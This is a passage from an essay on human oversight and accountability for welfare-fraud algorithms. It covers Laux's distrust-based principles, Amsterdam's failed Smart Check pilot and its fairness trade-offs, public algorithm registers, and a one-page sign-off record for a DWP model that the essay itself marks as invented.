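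Laux borrows an idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Voters can remove politicians, and courts can overrule officials, because everyone knows that people in power may be incompetent or dishonest. Laux applies the same attitude to the people who oversee AI, in six principles:

- Institutions should justify how they use and oversee AI, with evidence that the overseers are competent.
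- Auditors should rotate, so that they don't grow too close to the companies they check.
- Groups should make important decisions together.
- No oversight body should be able to keep expanding its powers.
- People should be able to appeal, complain and sue.
- The public should be able to see how oversight works and how well it performs.

These principles can conflict. An auditor who has to move on after two years takes what she has learned about the system with her. The size of a group also matters. The draft AI Act required two people to confirm certain biometric identifications. Laux thinks that the second person may guard against bad motives, but that pooling judgements usually takes at least three people to improve accuracy much.

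Laux also distinguishes overseers who can affect a decision before it is made from those who can only correct it afterwards, such as auditors and appeal bodies. A developer who sets a cut-off affects every decision in advance, but Laux would give developers oversight duties only case by case, mainly where a system keeps changing in use. This seems too narrow, because DWP's cut-off for advances matters to every claimant even if nobody ever changes it.

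### Amsterdam tries to build a fair system

Amsterdam tried much of what Green and Laux recommend. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Caseworkers made the selections at the time, and more than half of the investigations found nothing wrong. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people at home, so a needless investigation can distress applicants and delay money they urgently need. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

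The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a fifteen-member committee that included welfare recipients and their advocates, did not. After council members objected, the city cut the number of variables and removed age. In March 2022 the council still called for the experiment to stop, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The council could only advise, and the city went ahead.

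Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the city's final model, which used fifteen variables, including a person's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The model learned from past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. It flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

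The city also had to choose what "fair" meant. The table shows how the first version treated two groups under four possible definitions.

| What fairness would make equal | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
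| Share wrongly flagged among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was worse for non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and worse for Dutch applicants by the last. An imperfect model generally can't be equal on all four when groups differ in how often their applications actually need investigating. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That was a reasonable choice, but a political one that testing could not have settled.

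Before using the model on anyone, the city ran it on about eleven months of past applications, and experts investigated the flagged ones again without consequences for the applicants. People with non-Western nationalities were nearly twice as likely as those with Western ones to be wrongly flagged. The city had also checked its caseworkers, which few governments do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens.

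The data team then changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had needed investigating and more to those whose applications had not. It did the reverse for Western applicants. This removed most of the gap but widened another, between full-time parents and everyone else.

In 2023 the city tested the new version on about 1,600 live applications (Braun, Geiger and Guo, 2025, *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA*). It had decided beforehand to check whether the model was unbiased and whether it did better than people. The model failed on both counts. Investigations went up instead of down, and the model was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

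Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was too low. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people, so the model probably overestimated how many people needed investigating. The city could easily have raised the cut-off, but the new bias was harder to explain.

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the politician in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he had ended the pilot. He said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with such a biased algorithm.

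### Did the process work?

The model failed, but the process worked quite well. The city stopped after a limited trial, a politician announced the decision under his own name, and outsiders could examine the model. By contrast, the Dutch tax authority used its childcare model for six years, and even the regulator struggled to find out what was in it.

But it cost hundreds of thousands of euros over several years, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The city's early tests mostly checked the model rather than whether staff could catch its errors, which Green would have wanted to know. Anyone who requires evidence that a new system works should also require it of the existing process. When Smart Check ended, Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whom its own figures had shown to be biased. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but, according to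 Braun and colleagues, has postponed it several times.

People who took part still disagree about what the city should have learned. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought the project had unfixable problems from the start because it judged people by data about how others had behaved. IJmker, a city councillor, complained that the process had pushed aside questions such as what bias is and whether profiling is justified, which a checklist cannot settle. The Participation Council had raised much the same question more than a year before the pilot. If it had been able to block the project, the city would have saved the money but learned less about its caseworkers.

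### Proposals for particular choices

Other proposals are narrower, and each covers only some of the design choices.

A legislature can fix the variables by law, as Poland's Constitutional Tribunal required for the profiling of unemployed people. This makes elected politicians responsible for the list and makes it hard for a ministry to quietly add a variable such as nationality. They are responsible for the weights and cut-offs only if the law covers those too, and passing a new law every time a model is retrained would be impractical.

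When a government buys a system, the vendor may already have chosen the target, the variables and the categories. The American legal scholars Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argue that such a purchase is a policy decision, so agencies should seek expert advice, involve the public and give written reasons. Under their approach, a job centre buying a profiling tool would have to explain why the tool should predict who is "likely to find work within seven months", as well as comparing price and performance as in an ordinary tender.

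Public registers cover whatever officials decide to publish. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register lists Amsterdam's Smart Check under the title *Researchworthiness*. The entry describes the kinds of data the model used and the steps staff took after a flag, and it lists several impact assessments. But it omits the 0.56 cut-off, and the only contact is a general email address. The entry was last updated in September 2025, almost two years after the pilot ended. It marks the model as out of use but still describes it as fairer and more effective than the existing process, without mentioning that the pilot showed otherwise.

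A register can disclose more. In Rotterdam, an earlier model for choosing which benefit recipients to re-examine was biased against groups including women, parents and people who spoke Dutch as a second language. The Algorithm Register's entry *reexamining benefit recipients* records that the city stopped work on an improved model because it could not rule out a link between the data and people's origins. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that examining the earlier model's categories and their history in Dutch welfare policy could have revealed its biases before anyone used it. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether the earlier model flagged vulnerable groups too often. Outsiders could have raised the question if the city had published the categories before using the model.

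According to Green, the 2021 version of Canada's directive on automated decisions requires federal agencies to assess a system in advance, and requires a human to make the final decision where the system's impact is likely to be high or very high. The assessment can cover the system's design, but the agency doesn't need public approval, and Green doubts that the human decision-maker adds much protection.

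A right to contest the category would let the people affected challenge the system's design. DWP claimants can appeal only against the refusal of an advance. A better complaint procedure would send objections about the target, variables or cut-off to whoever chose them, with a deadline for a reasoned answer. Charities should be able to complain too, since a single claimant rarely sees a pattern across cases. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly. But appeals are mainly meant to correct mistakes, and they can do that even if people remain suspicious. The study also recommends involving vulnerable groups in development.

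Private companies need a different approach, since no council votes on an employer's hiring software. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* proposes codes of conduct, impact statements and stronger protection for whistleblowers. This protection may be especially useful because a data scientist who knows that a variable stands in for race may be bound by a confidentiality agreement.

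### Who could change a category?

Most organisations already have several people who oversee a system in different ways. *Keeping an Eye on AI* sorts their work into three layers:

| Layer | What people in it can do | Who did similar work on Smart Check |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Stop or change single outputs | Staff who checked each flagged application |
| Systemic | Recalibrate, retrain or redesign the system, or change the task and the organisation around it | The data team that reweighted the training cases |
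| Compliance | Enforce laws and contracts, for example by requiring retraining | The data protection officer |

People in the systemic layer can change a category because they are allowed to redesign the system. A compliance officer can force a change if the category breaks the law, but a lawful category can still be a poor measure. A caseworker in the real-time layer can only report that the wrong people keep being labelled "investigation-worthy", and this helps only if somebody in the systemic layer has to read the report and reply.

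Even the systemic layer may lack the authority it needs. Amsterdam's data team could change the weights, but a data scientist was hardly the right person to decide whether the city should profile applicants at all. The framework requires organisations to assign oversight tasks explicitly. They should also explicitly assign each design choice to someone with the power to change it.

### A one-page record for an advance

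DWP could do this for its advances model on one page. The record below is invented, including the job titles and the limits in the last column, but it draws on what the department has published. It assumes that officials' past refusals served as the label for fraud. The page would start with the model's version number, the date, and an expiry date one year later.

| Choice | Decision | Who signs | What reopens it |
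|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Stop fraud before payment, instead of finding the claimants who need money soonest | Minister | The delays cost claimants more than the checks save |
| Target variable | Past refusals, as a proxy for fraud | Director of fraud policy | A blind review finds many honest people among the refusals |
| Categories | High risk and everyone else, with no category for honest mistakes | Director of fraud policy | Most successful appeals involve honest mistakes |
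| Variables | A confidential list, with a reason for each | Head of data science | One group is referred 1.5 times as often as another but refused no more often |
| Weights | Fitted to advances from stated years | Head of data science | Any retraining |
| Cut-off | The score that produces as many reviews as staff can do in 20 minutes each | Head of operations | The average review falls below 15 minutes |
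| Display | The official sees the claim but not the score | Head of operations | Staff can't explain delays to claimants |
| Prompt | None | Head of data science | Anyone adds a language model, whose exact prompt and version then go here |
| This claim | Approve or decline, on the evidence in the file | The official | The claimant appeals |

An official who reviews a sixty-year-old's request approves only the final decision and is responsible only for that decision. If the model keeps sending him valid claims from sixty-year-olds, the head of data science has to address the problem.

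DWP would have had to reopen the record once its own figures showed that the model referred older claimants more often and less accurately. A named person would then have had to sign the decision to keep using the model until it was retrained, and set a deadline for the retraining.

A record like this could create new scapegoats if a manager insists on a target and then has a junior data scientist sign for it. To prevent this, nobody should sign for a choice they can't change, and anyone who advised against a choice should be able to record their objection. Managers may also sign without reading, as approvers do. The expiry date means they have to look again at least once a year, and a column for rejected alternatives would make it harder to pretend there was nothing to decide.

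Departments can publish most of the record, because the purpose, the target, the reasons for the cut-off and the names of the people who signed would give a fraudster very little help. They will reasonably object that fraudsters could exploit a published list of variables, so that list can stay confidential. Auditors could still check it, as the IMA did for nationality.
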